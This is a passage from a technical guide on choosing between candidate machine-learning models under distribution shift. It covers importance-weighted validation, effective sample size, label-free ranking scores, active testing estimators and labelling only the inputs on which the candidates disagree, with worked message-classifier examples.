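Weighting removes the bias at the price of a larger variance. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, show that the weights directly scale the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/n) × (E_p[w² ℓ²] − R²)

The squared weights matter because an example that counts five times also contributes its luck five times. If the size of the weights has nothing to do with where a candidate errs, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is about E_p[w²] times that of n ordinary target labels. The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number of unweighted examples:

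ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E_p[w²]

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. In the message example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.78, so 1,000 old labels have an effective sample size of 360.

A standard case shows how fast the value of old labels falls. Suppose that each input is a single number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that its mean moves from 0 to m. The ratio of the two densities is

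w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The logarithm of the weight is then normal with variance m². *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing samples from gravitational-wave analyses, gives the fraction of samples that survives for such weights as exp(−σ²), where σ² is the variance of the log weights. Here σ² = m², so the effective sample size is n × exp(−m²).

| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Mean squared weight | Worth of 1,000 old labels |
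|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 105 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.1 |

With several independent features, the squared shifts add up. If twenty features each move by half a standard deviation, m² = 5, and 1,000 old labels are about as useful as seven new ones. Images and text have far more than twenty features, so weighting on their raw inputs is rarely practical.

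The effective sample size computed from a sample's weights is often too high. At m = 2, half of the mean squared weight comes from inputs more than four standard deviations above the old mean, and only about 3 in 100,000 old inputs lie there. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them, so the computed figure will tend to be well above the true value of about 18. A change in spread can be even worse than a change in mean. For normal distributions, the mean squared weight is infinite if the old standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the new one.

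### Choosing between candidates with weighted labels

The same importance weights apply to every candidate, so part of the noise cancels in a comparison of two candidates. The estimated gap between them is the weighted average of their differences in loss, and only examples where their losses differ contribute to it.

After weighting, one long message counts as much as nine short ones, and A and B disagree more often on long messages. For this comparison, 1,000 old labels are therefore only as informative as about 244 random target labels, not 360. Picking A with 90 percent reliability takes about 235 old labels or 57 new ones. A sample of 100 old labels should contain only one or two discordant long messages. About a quarter of such samples contain none, and in those B usually wins on the short messages. Overall, A wins in about three-quarters of samples of this size, whereas the normal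 approximation from the previous section gives 80 percent.

The approximation is optimistic because the weighted estimate is skewed. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, drew 10,000 samples at each of several sample sizes from a source distribution somewhat narrower than the target. Most samples missed the rare examples with large weights and underestimated the risk, while a few included them and overestimated it by a lot. With two examples per sample, underestimates were about twice as common as overestimates. The skew also affected which version of a simple linear classifier had the lowest estimated risk, but this effect had nearly disappeared at 32 examples. That threshold comes from a problem with one input feature, and Kouw and Loog expect higher-dimensional problems to need more examples. A large test set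 may have the same problem as a small one if a few weights dominate it.

Knowing the exact weights doesn't solve this. In an earlier experiment, *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Kouw and Loog, 2016) used 100 old examples to decide how strongly to shrink the coefficients of a linear classifier. When the variance within each class was four times as large in the target data, the best setting averaged 296. Unweighted validation gave an average of 4, and weighting by the true density ratio raised it to 77, which was still far too low. Weighting by ratios estimated with four different methods gave averages between −14 and 64.

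Kouw, Krijthe and Loog reduce the damage from large weights with a *control variate*, a quantity whose true average the analyst knows and which tends to rise and fall with the estimate. The weights themselves qualify, because their average over the source distribution is always exactly 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.2, the sample has too many heavy examples, and the estimate needs a correction:

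R̂_β(f) = (1/n) Σ [w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − β(w(xᵢ) − 1)]

The best β is the covariance between the weighted loss and the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. Using it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. In 100,000 simulated data sets with 50 old examples each, the correction made almost no difference on average. In the tenth of data sets with the most variable weights, plain weighting chose much worse settings and the corrected version did not, so the correction mainly protects against such cases. It lowers the variance of the estimated gap between A and B by only about 9 percent, because the weights are weakly related to which of the two is wrong on a given message.

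Another remedy is to make the weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino describe *flattened* weights, w(x)^λ with λ between 0 and 1, and *relative* weights, q(x)/[(1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x)], which can never exceed 1/λ. Both make the estimates more stable but add some bias, and for ranking the bias can outweigh the gain in stability. Taking the square root of the weights in the message example raises the effective sample size from 360 to 800 per 1,000 labels. But it also treats the deployment as if only a quarter of the messages were long, which shrinks A's apparent lead from 5 points to 1.5. A reliable choice then requires about 820 old labels instead of 235.

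### Where the weights come from

The auditor has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* reports that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly, because density estimation is hard. Most later methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights that make the weighted averages of many functions of the old inputs match the averages of the same functions of the target inputs.

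A simpler way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from target inputs and convert its output into a weight:

w(x) = (n_old / n_target) × P(target | x) / P(old | x)

With equal numbers of old and target messages, a long message has an 83 percent chance of being from the target pool, so its weight is 0.83/0.17, or about 5. If the classifier tells the two sets apart almost perfectly, the weights become extreme and the old labels are of little use.

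*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) applies this idea to neural networks. Its method, *deep embedded validation* (DEV), trains the classifier on each candidate's internal features instead of the raw inputs, and adds the control variate. The test networks had been trained in a way that brought the features of old and target inputs closer together, which keeps the weights small. In one test, the old data were computer-rendered images, the target data were photographs, and the candidates were versions of one method with different settings. The table gives the target accuracy of the version each procedure chose.

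| Basis for the choice | Accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| Old labels without weights | 66.4% |
| Old labels with weights from a standard network's features | 54.7% |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2% |
| DEV | 72.4% |
| Target labels | 72.6% |

Models chosen by DEV scored only 0.1 points lower than models chosen by target labels. Ordinary importance weighting did worse than no weighting, which You and colleagues attribute to unstable weights. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark of neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, still uses DEV to choose models, along with importance-weighted validation.

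An auditor comparing unrelated finished models has less reason to expect such a result. Nobody has adapted the models' features to the target pool, so the weights may be large. Each candidate also gets its own weights, so less of the noise cancels when the auditor compares their estimated error rates. DEV also assumes that the right answers depend on the features in the same way in the old and new settings. If a candidate's features ignored message length, DEV could give short and long messages the same weight, and the candidate's estimated error rate would stay near its error rate on the old data even if it failed on long messages.

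Under **label shift**, each class gets a weight, instead of each input. Black-box shift estimation, which Kimura and Hino summarise, infers the new class proportions from a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of harmful messages and 10 percent of harmless ones in the old data, and 24 percent of all messages in the target pool. Harmful messages must then make up 20 percent of the pool, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they made up 10 percent of the old data, they get a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and harmless messages get 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89.

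**Stratification.** Weights can also be replaced by a small number of groups. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, estimate each input's probability of belonging to the old data and cut the inputs into five groups by that probability. Within a group, old and target inputs look roughly alike. An older result that they cite suggests that five groups remove at least 90 percent of the bias for many continuous distributions. The variance is lower than with weights, because a small error in a probability near zero changes a weight enormously but rarely moves an input to another group. Autenrieth and colleagues used the groups to train models for astronomy. For an audit, the natural counterpart is to compute each candidate's error rate in every group and average the results in the target proportions:

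R̂(f) = Σ (share of target pool in group j) × (error rate on old labels in group j)

A group with many target inputs and few old labels is then easy to spot.

### When old labels mislead

The derivation divides by p(x), so it fails for inputs that occur in deployment but never in the old data. If the old test set had contained no long messages, every short message would get the same weight, the effective sample size would equal the actual sample size, and the auditor would confidently deploy B. Having very few such inputs in the old data is almost as bad as having none. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of estimating an average over values more than five standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, where ten million random draws yield about three usable points.

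The classifier that separates old from target inputs can reveal such a hole, because it will classify some target inputs correctly with near certainty. New labels are then most useful inside the hole. If 1,000 old labels cover the short messages, about 21 new labels on long messages give a 90 percent chance of picking A, whereas drawing at random from the whole pool would take 57. This only works if the old labels are still correct for short messages.

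Old labels also mislead under concept shift, which an auditor can't detect from unlabelled inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that predict sets of possible answers. To detect concept shift, the auditor needs at least some current labels, for instance from an expert who relabels a sample of old examples under the new rules.

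### Old labels of different ages

Many organisations label a few examples every week, so their old labels come from a series of slightly different distributions. Using only the latest week gives a noisy comparison, and using the whole archive may give an outdated one. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the length of the window from the data. For the k most recent periods, the error of the estimated gap is at most

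(largest change in the gap within the window) + (sampling noise, which shrinks as the window grows)

The first term is unknown, so the method estimates it by comparing the window's average with the averages of all shorter windows, counting only differences too large to be noise. It then uses the window with the smallest total. Because the method compares two candidates by their difference in loss, it can keep old labels from a time when both did better, as long as the gap between them was similar. With more than two candidates, it runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

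Unlike importance weighting, this method allows the labelling rule to change, because it includes labels from the current period in the comparison. Han and colleagues tested it on estimating what share of new machine-learning papers concerned deep learning, with five validation labels a week over 200 weeks. The chosen model's excess error was 0.0024, against 0.0067 with only the latest week's labels and 0.0019 with the whole archive. On Dubai apartment prices, which changed more abruptly, the error was 0.071 with either the adaptive window or the latest month's labels, and 0.095 with the whole archive. A fixed window did slightly better than the adaptive one in each case, but it was a different window each time, and nobody would have known in advance which to use.

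### Ranking from unlabelled data alone

Some methods rank candidates from their outputs on the target pool, without any new labels. No such method can be reliable in every case, because for any set of outputs from A and B, one possible set of right answers favours A on every disagreement and another favours B. A label-free ranking therefore always depends on an assumption about how a model's outputs relate to its errors.

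The most common assumption is that better models are more confident. One score is the average probability a model gives to its top answer. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) also uses old labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on the old data, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above that threshold.

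*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores and found that the best ones also increase when a model spreads its answers over the classes. The most reliable was the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. With two classes, a model that is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer with certainty scores 0.71, and one that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. The table shows Spearman's correlation between each score's ranking of the models and their true ranking.

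| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, rebuilt test set | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Average over all data sets | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

ATC ranks models almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet, but the old accuracies already give nearly the right ranking there. Confidence is almost useless for ranking models on the tissue slides, where the old ranking is a poor guide and a substitute would help most.

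The nuclear norm favours predictions spread evenly across classes, which is a problem for safety classifiers because harmful inputs are usually rare. If 1 percent of messages are harmful, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.77, while one that confidently flags half of all messages scores 1. When Deng and colleagues used scores of this type to estimate a single model's accuracy, the scores became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common.

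Agreement between models is another possible signal. With two candidates it can't produce a ranking, because A agrees with B exactly as often as B agrees with A. Three or more two-class models allow a calculation if their errors are independent. Writing e for an error rate, any two models then satisfy

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and three pairs give three equations for three error rates, if each model does better than chance. Real models tend to fail on the same examples. A and B would agree on 78 percent of target messages if their errors were independent, but they actually agree on 91 percent, so the calculation would make them look more accurate than they are. It would also reward a mediocre model for resembling the others.

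Label-free ranking can come very close to the true order in a favourable case. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models across hospitals and reports correlations of up to 0.943 with the true order. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that only two adjacent models are swapped. However, this is the best result, and chance can greatly affect the correlation when there are only six models. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) cautions that a label-free score can, in an extreme case, be high for a model with low accuracy.

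Rankings made without labels are much more reliable when the true accuracies are further apart. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted a second model to predict where a text classifier would fail, then used the predictions to rank 15 settings by the classifier's accuracy. For offensive tweets from 15 cities, where accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the best predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true one. For 15 categories of Amazon reviews, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the best average was 0.392, and several predictors did slightly worse than chance. The correlations rose when the researchers added artificial errors to widen the differences. They ranked settings for one model rather than models for one setting, but small differences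 should be just as hard to detect in either case. Label-free scores are therefore more likely to identify a candidate whose accuracy has collapsed on the target data than to show which of two good candidates is better.

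## Active testing of each model's error

Old labels and label-free scores often fail to separate two good candidates, and the auditor then has to pay for new labels. If the auditor samples inputs at random, most of the new labels go to inputs that the model gets right. *Active testing* labels more of the inputs on which the model probably fails, then reweights the results so that the extra failures don't inflate the estimate. It is designed to estimate one model's risk precisely. An auditor can run it on each candidate and rank the estimates, though this is rarely the cheapest way to rank them.

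### Sampling where errors are likely

The method relies on a *surrogate*, an auxiliary model that guesses the missing labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use it in a loop:

1. Train the surrogate on existing labelled data to give a probability for each possible answer to an input.
2. For every unlabelled input in the pool, calculate the candidate's expected loss according to the surrogate. With right-or-wrong scoring, this is the probability that the candidate's answer is wrong.
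3. Draw one input at random, with a probability proportional to its expected loss, and have the expert label it.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The average loss on these inputs is too high, because the procedure goes looking for errors. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) removes this bias with weights:

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ ℓₘ

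vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th labelled input, and qₘ is the probability that the procedure would pick that input from those still unlabelled. Under random sampling, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. An input that was more likely than average to be picked gets a weight below 1, and a less likely one gets a weight above 1. The auditor sets these probabilities and so knows them exactly, whereas importance weights, which make the same kind of correction for old labels, rely on probabilities the auditor has to estimate.

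Suppose that classifier A gets only message 1 wrong in a pool of four, so its true error rate is 25 percent. The surrogate gives the four messages error probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the auditor can label only two of them. If message 1 is drawn first, its weight is 1 + (2/3) × [1/(4 × 0.6) − 1] = 0.61, and the estimate is 0.61/2, or 30.6 percent. If message 2 is drawn first, the probability of drawing message 1 next rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and message 1's weight if drawn is 1/(3 × 0.75) = 0.44.

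| Order of labels | Chance | Weight of message 1 | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 first | 60% | 0.61 | 30.6% |
| Message 2, then 1 | 15% | 0.44 | 22.2% |
| Message 3 or 4, then 1 | 13.3% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Message 1 not labelled | 11.7% | – | 0% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their chances, is exactly 25 percent. Without the weights it would be 44 percent. Estimates from two randomly chosen messages are also correct on average, but each one is either 0 or 50 percent. The standard deviation is 25 percentage points for random sampling and 9.6 for active testing.

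A misleading surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If A's error were on message 3, to which the surrogate gave a probability of only 0.1, the average estimate would still be 25 percent. But single estimates would run as high as 150 percent, and the standard deviation would be 42 points, much higher than with random sampling. To limit this loss of precision, Kossen and colleagues give every input a minimum chance of selection.

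### How good the surrogate has to be

If the auditor could sample examples in exact proportion to their true losses, a single label would give the exact risk. That would require already knowing the losses, so the gain in practice depends on how well the surrogate predicts them.

Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts only A's average error rates by message length, 5 percent for short messages and 15 percent for long ones. Sampling in proportion to these rates sends three-quarters of the labels to long messages and finds errors faster. But each error on a short message now counts double, and the variance per label is still 0.09, as with random sampling. With right-or-wrong scoring and a large pool, these two effects cancel whenever the surrogate's error probabilities are correct and none is zero.

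*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a less extreme rule that does better. It samples in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, which here is the square root of the error probability. In the message example this saves about 7 percent of the labels. A sharper surrogate would save more. If it could pick out a fifth of the messages on which A fails 40 percent of the time, leaving an error rate of 2.5 percent on the rest, the square-root rule would take half of its labels from that fifth and need 40 percent fewer labels overall.

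Kossen and colleagues measured larger savings on images. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most of these tests used cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes far more than less confident ones, so a few images account for much of the total loss and finding them improves the estimate. The gain was similar for plain accuracy on CIFAR-10. The minimum chance of selection may help there, since it also makes the sampling less extreme.

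Using a candidate as its own surrogate misses the candidate's confident mistakes, because the two sets of predictions always match. When Kossen and colleagues used a standard image network as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, which takes much less compute, was the best surrogate for that network, apparently because it made different mistakes. An ensemble of five small networks also worked better than one larger network.

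### Filling in the missing losses

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose inputs. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, also use it to calculate the result. An *active surrogate estimator* (ASE) averages the surrogate's expected loss over the whole pool:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ E[ℓ(f(xᵢ), y)], with y drawn from the surrogate's probabilities for xᵢ

The audit labels serve only to improve the surrogate. No label carries a large weight, so one unexpected label can't change the estimate much, and the variance is low. But the estimate is biased whenever the surrogate is wrong on average, and more labels help only if the surrogate learns from them.

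This also changes which inputs are worth labelling. The ASE scores each input by its *expected weighted disagreement* (XWED), which is high when plausible versions of the surrogate disagree about the answer and the answer matters for the candidate's loss. The procedure labels the highest-scoring input and needs no random draw, because there are no sampling probabilities to correct for.

On the same three image datasets, with no shift, a surrogate trained on 40,000 labelled images was good enough for the ASE to beat LURE without any test labels, even when LURE had up to 50. This label-free estimate works only while the new data resemble the old.

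An ASE is risky for ranking. With right-or-wrong scoring, a candidate's estimated error rate is 1 minus the average probability that the surrogate gives to the candidate's answers, so the candidate that agrees most with the surrogate ranks first. A candidate that shares the surrogate's architecture or training data has an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

### When the deployment data are new to the surrogate

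Kossen and colleagues tested both estimators under a severe shift. They trained the candidate to recognise handwritten digits using 2,000 examples that included no sevens, while the test pool of 60,000 digits had sevens in their normal proportion. The surrogate started with the same training data, so at first it had no examples of sevens either.

When the surrogate was retrained regularly on the new labels, the ASE was more accurate than LURE and random sampling. Without retraining, neither the ASE nor LURE did better than random sampling at any budget. A surrogate trained only on the old data makes the same mistakes as the candidates, so an auditor facing a shift has to use some labels to retrain it.

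Reweighting the old data fails for deployment inputs that have no counterpart in it. *Adaptive Labeling for Efficient Out-of-distribution Model Evaluation* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system with labels only for patients whom doctors had decided to examine. The paper's method keeps a probability distribution over the possible correct labels for all inputs. Before requesting each batch of labels, it simulates the labels that different batches might return and calculates how much uncertainty about the model's risk would remain. It then sends the expert the batch expected to leave the least uncertainty.

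The full version, *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), reports tests on simulated data and hospital records. The population had 51 clusters, the initial labels came from only one of them, and the method chose ten batches of five inputs to label. Looking only one batch ahead beat random sampling by a wide margin. Labelling the most uncertain inputs, a common rule in active learning, was sometimes worse than random sampling, because such inputs can be near-duplicates of one another or too unusual to affect the average much.

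These tests do not closely resemble a real audit, because the model under evaluation always predicted zero and, in the hospital data, a random forest's outputs replaced the recorded outcomes. Mittal and colleagues also found that the probability distribution was hard to keep accurate as new labels arrived when neural networks supplied it.

### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the training with a fixed prompt that contains a few randomly chosen, labelled examples. This is consistent with the result on digits, because the examples in the prompt come from the test data.

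LURE reduced squared error by a median of 32 percent compared with random sampling on four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, with budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling would therefore need about 47 percent more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a candidate with 70 billion. The ASE was mostly worse than LURE, as expected with a crude surrogate.

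Wrong labels caused the one clear failure, on a set of film reviews. When a confident surrogate predicts almost no loss on a review, that review has a tiny chance of selection and a large weight if selected. If its label is wrong, the candidate's correct answer counts as a serious mistake, which the weight then multiplies. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75 percent had wrong labels, and the problem disappeared once Berrada and colleagues removed high-loss reviews from the pool. An auditor could have a second expert check the label of any review with both a high loss and a large weight.

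Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single audit by resampling its weighted losses. Their nominal 95 percent intervals for that error contained the true value 88 percent of the time.

**Neyman allocation.** Weights cause more trouble when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that two versions of LURE did no better than random sampling on such tasks. The surrogate too often predicted that questions would be easy when the candidate got them wrong, and these questions dominated the estimate. Liu and colleagues instead divide the pool into groups, sample at random within each, and average the groups' losses in proportion to their size, as in the stratified estimate for old labels. Every input in a group has the same weight, and the estimate is unbiased however poor the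 grouping. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best number of labels for a group is proportional to Nₕσₕ, its size times the standard deviation of the loss within it. In the example where a surrogate picks out a fifth of the messages, that fifth would get 44 percent of the labels, and the auditor would need 45 percent fewer labels than with random sampling.

The true σₕ is unknown, so Liu and colleagues approximate it. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts its answers by meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups by how widely the answers vary. The number of labels for a group is then proportional to

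Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

where pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that express the most common meaning. The square root is never above 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. That caution limits both the damage from a poor surrogate and the possible gain. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28 percent lower than with random sampling, and the average saving in labels was 22.9 percent.

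A model's confidence is hard to compare between multiple-choice questions because the answer options differ. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turn the model's second-ranked answer into a statement and ask a model whether it is true or false. They then use the probabilities of "true" and "false" to choose which questions to label.

Across two medical benchmarks and one science benchmark, the best of nine rules for choosing questions cut the estimation error by about 40 percent. Seven of the nine had a higher average error than random sampling, and sampling by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error. An auditor could therefore get the 40 percent reduction only by picking the right rule in advance.

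**Prediction-powered active testing.** An automated labeller can supply a proxy label, a cheap judgment that may be wrong, for every input in the pool. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use these labels as a control variate, the device that the previous section applied to importance weights:

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ [ℓₘ − λ(ℓ̃ₘ − R̃)]

Here ℓ̃ₘ is the loss computed with the proxy label, R̃ is the average of these losses over the whole pool, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 0, the formula is plain LURE. With λ = 1 and perfect proxy labels, the term in brackets equals the true risk for every input, so any random sample would give the exact risk.

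The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy labels are poor. The gain again depends on ρ, which here is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. If the two have a similar spread, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above 0.5, and a more cautious choice of λ = 0.5 does so when ρ is above 0.25. The method is also less likely to sample inputs whose proxy labels are probably right, because their true labels would add little information. In tests on tabular data and images, it was more accurate than earlier methods, and its confidence intervals reached their stated coverage with fewer labels.

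### Borrowing from earlier models' results

If many earlier models have answered the same questions, their results show which questions are hard and which tend to be right or wrong together. *Item response models*, which come from educational testing, describe this with a few numbers:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. Once a and b are estimated from earlier results, a few dozen answers give an estimate of a new model's θ, and the formula predicts the model's remaining answers.

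Other methods choose a small set of questions to represent the whole benchmark. *Anchor Points* (2023) picks questions whose results predict many others. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas and replaces the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100. Its estimates of a model's accuracy are off by less than 2 points on average, while 100 random questions would give an average error of about 4 points for a model with 60 percent accuracy. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) picks a separate set for each new model, using earlier models that behave like it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends such prediction to cases where the earlier models answered different questions.

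Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven methods of predicting a new model's full benchmark score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models came from the same mix as the earlier ones, selecting the questions carefully added little. A simple method that draws 50 random questions and predicts the full score with a regression on the earlier models' results did nearly as well as any other. Its average error was 37 percent lower than that of the plain average of the 50 answers, and the plain average would need about 125 random questions to match it. The best method reduced the error by 42 percent, and the best item response method by 30 percent.

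These gains largely disappeared when the new models were better than all the earlier ones. Most methods then did no better than the plain average, because they had learned the relationships among weaker models' results. *Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) kept a modest advantage, which shrank as the new models differed more from the old ones. It predicts the new model's result on each question and uses the random sample to correct the average prediction. Auditors often compare new models because they expect them to be better, so this case matters most.

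Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine earlier results with active testing. Their method, *factorized active querying* (FAQ), describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts the chance of a correct answer from how well the two lists match. It starts a new model at the average of the earlier ones and updates its list after every answer. Early questions are mainly those that reveal most about the new model, and later ones are mainly those whose results are hard to predict. Each answer contributes

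(average predicted accuracy over all questions) + (actual result − predicted result) / (N × q)

where the actual result is 1 or 0 and q is the question's chance of selection. The estimate is the average of these contributions. It stays unbiased even if the predictions are bad, and the confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

Wu and colleagues used results from 2,200 models on a public leaderboard as history and tested FAQ on 2,200 later models. With complete results for the earlier models, the effective sample size was four to five times the number of questions asked. Coverage of the 95 percent intervals stayed close to 95 percent, even for the newest models. The budgets ranged from about 240 to 3,000 questions, so only the smallest match a typical audit. On a benchmark with no history, where FAQ had to use results from a different benchmark, the gain was at most 1.32 times. With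 no useful information, FAQ can't be expected to beat random sampling.

Earlier models usually have no scores on a new target pool. They can be scored only if someone has labelled the pool's inputs, and for classifiers those labels would score the new candidates too. Earlier results are more useful when each output must be judged separately. For example, a hospital group whose clinicians have graded twenty older chatbots on a fixed set of prompts could use those grades to reduce the number of new answers they need to grade. Earlier results also save computing time when the candidates need a lot of it.

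### Why precise risk estimates are a costly way to rank

Active testing aims to label the inputs that contribute most to a model's risk, which are often inputs that every candidate gets wrong. In the digit experiment, sampling by expected loss selected almost only sevens, which is useful for measuring the risk of a model trained without sevens. But if all the candidates had been trained without sevens, they would all fail on nearly all of the labelled digits, and the auditor would learn little about which was best.

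This problem would be large for the two message classifiers, even with a surrogate that predicted every error perfectly. If the auditor sampled messages in proportion to the combined loss of A and B, the 8 percent that both get wrong would count twice. They would take 16 of every 25 labels, or 64 percent, and leave only 9 for the discordant messages.

Testing each classifier on its own sample avoids that compromise but loses the benefit of pairing. The variances of the two estimates then add up to 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 per label, compared with 0.0875 when both classifiers share one random sample. Each classifier also needs its own labels, so reaching the same precision takes about five times as many labels in total. Active testing would have to save 80 percent of the labels on each classifier to match a shared random sample, and the savings measured on images and text classification are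 smaller than that.

The penalty for using separate samples is smaller when the candidates' errors overlap less. For C and D, which differ by 5 points but disagree on a third of the examples, separate samples need about 2.9 times as many labels as a shared random sample. If active testing cut the labels needed for each model by a factor of four, the auditor would need about 28 percent fewer labels than with the shared sample. If it cut them by only a third, the auditor would still need far more.

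LURE's weights also give an unbiased estimate of the difference between two candidates' losses. The auditor can then sample in proportion to the expected size of that difference, which is zero wherever the two candidates give the same answer.

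## Labelling the examples on which candidates disagree

Inputs on which two classifiers agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, so an auditor can run both on the target pool and label only the inputs where they disagree.

### The best sampling rule for two candidates

With each input scored +1, −1 or 0 as in the paired comparison, the average score over the pool is the gap. Suppose the auditor draws inputs from a pool of N with probability q(x) and, as in active testing, corrects for the uneven sampling with weights, here 1/(N × q(x)). Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, worked out which q gives a significance test the most power to tell the candidates apart. In large samples the power depends on the gap divided by its standard error, so the best q is the one with the smallest variance. The variance per label is

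σ² = (1/N²) Σ v(x) / q(x)

where v(x) is the expected value of (score − gap)² for input x. Raising q(x) for one input shrinks its own term but takes probability away from the others. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between any two inputs makes no difference, which requires v(x)/q(x)² to be the same for all of them. The best rule is therefore

q(x) ∝ √v(x)

In a two-class task, v(x) is easy to calculate. Where the candidates agree, the score is 0 and √v(x) equals the size of the gap. Where they disagree, the score is +1 or −1, and if r is the probability that the first candidate is right,

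v(x) = 1 − 2 × gap × (2r − 1) + gap²

With a gap of 5 points, √v(x) is 0.05 for an agreement and between 0.95 and 1.05 for a disagreement, whatever r is. So nearly all the sampling should go to disagreements, and it hardly matters which ones. The expert does not need to label the few agreements that the rule selects, since their score is 0 whatever the label.

The auditor doesn't know the gap or r in advance. Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the candidates' own predicted probabilities. With no such information, r is 0.5 and the expected gap is 0, so the rule reduces to drawing at random from the inputs on which the candidates disagree. In tests with two candidates, this simpler rule did almost as well as the full one.

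Those tests included spam filters trained on mail from different periods and two tasks that involved predicting numbers. The method needed 70 to 90 percent fewer labels than random sampling to find the better of two models equally often. For thirteen object recognisers, Sawade and colleagues averaged the best sampling distributions for all pairs of models and needed about 70 percent fewer labels.

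### What two-class comparisons save

Classifiers C and D disagree on 33 percent of examples, and C is right on 19 of every 33. If d is the share of disagreements, the number of labels for a chosen reliability is

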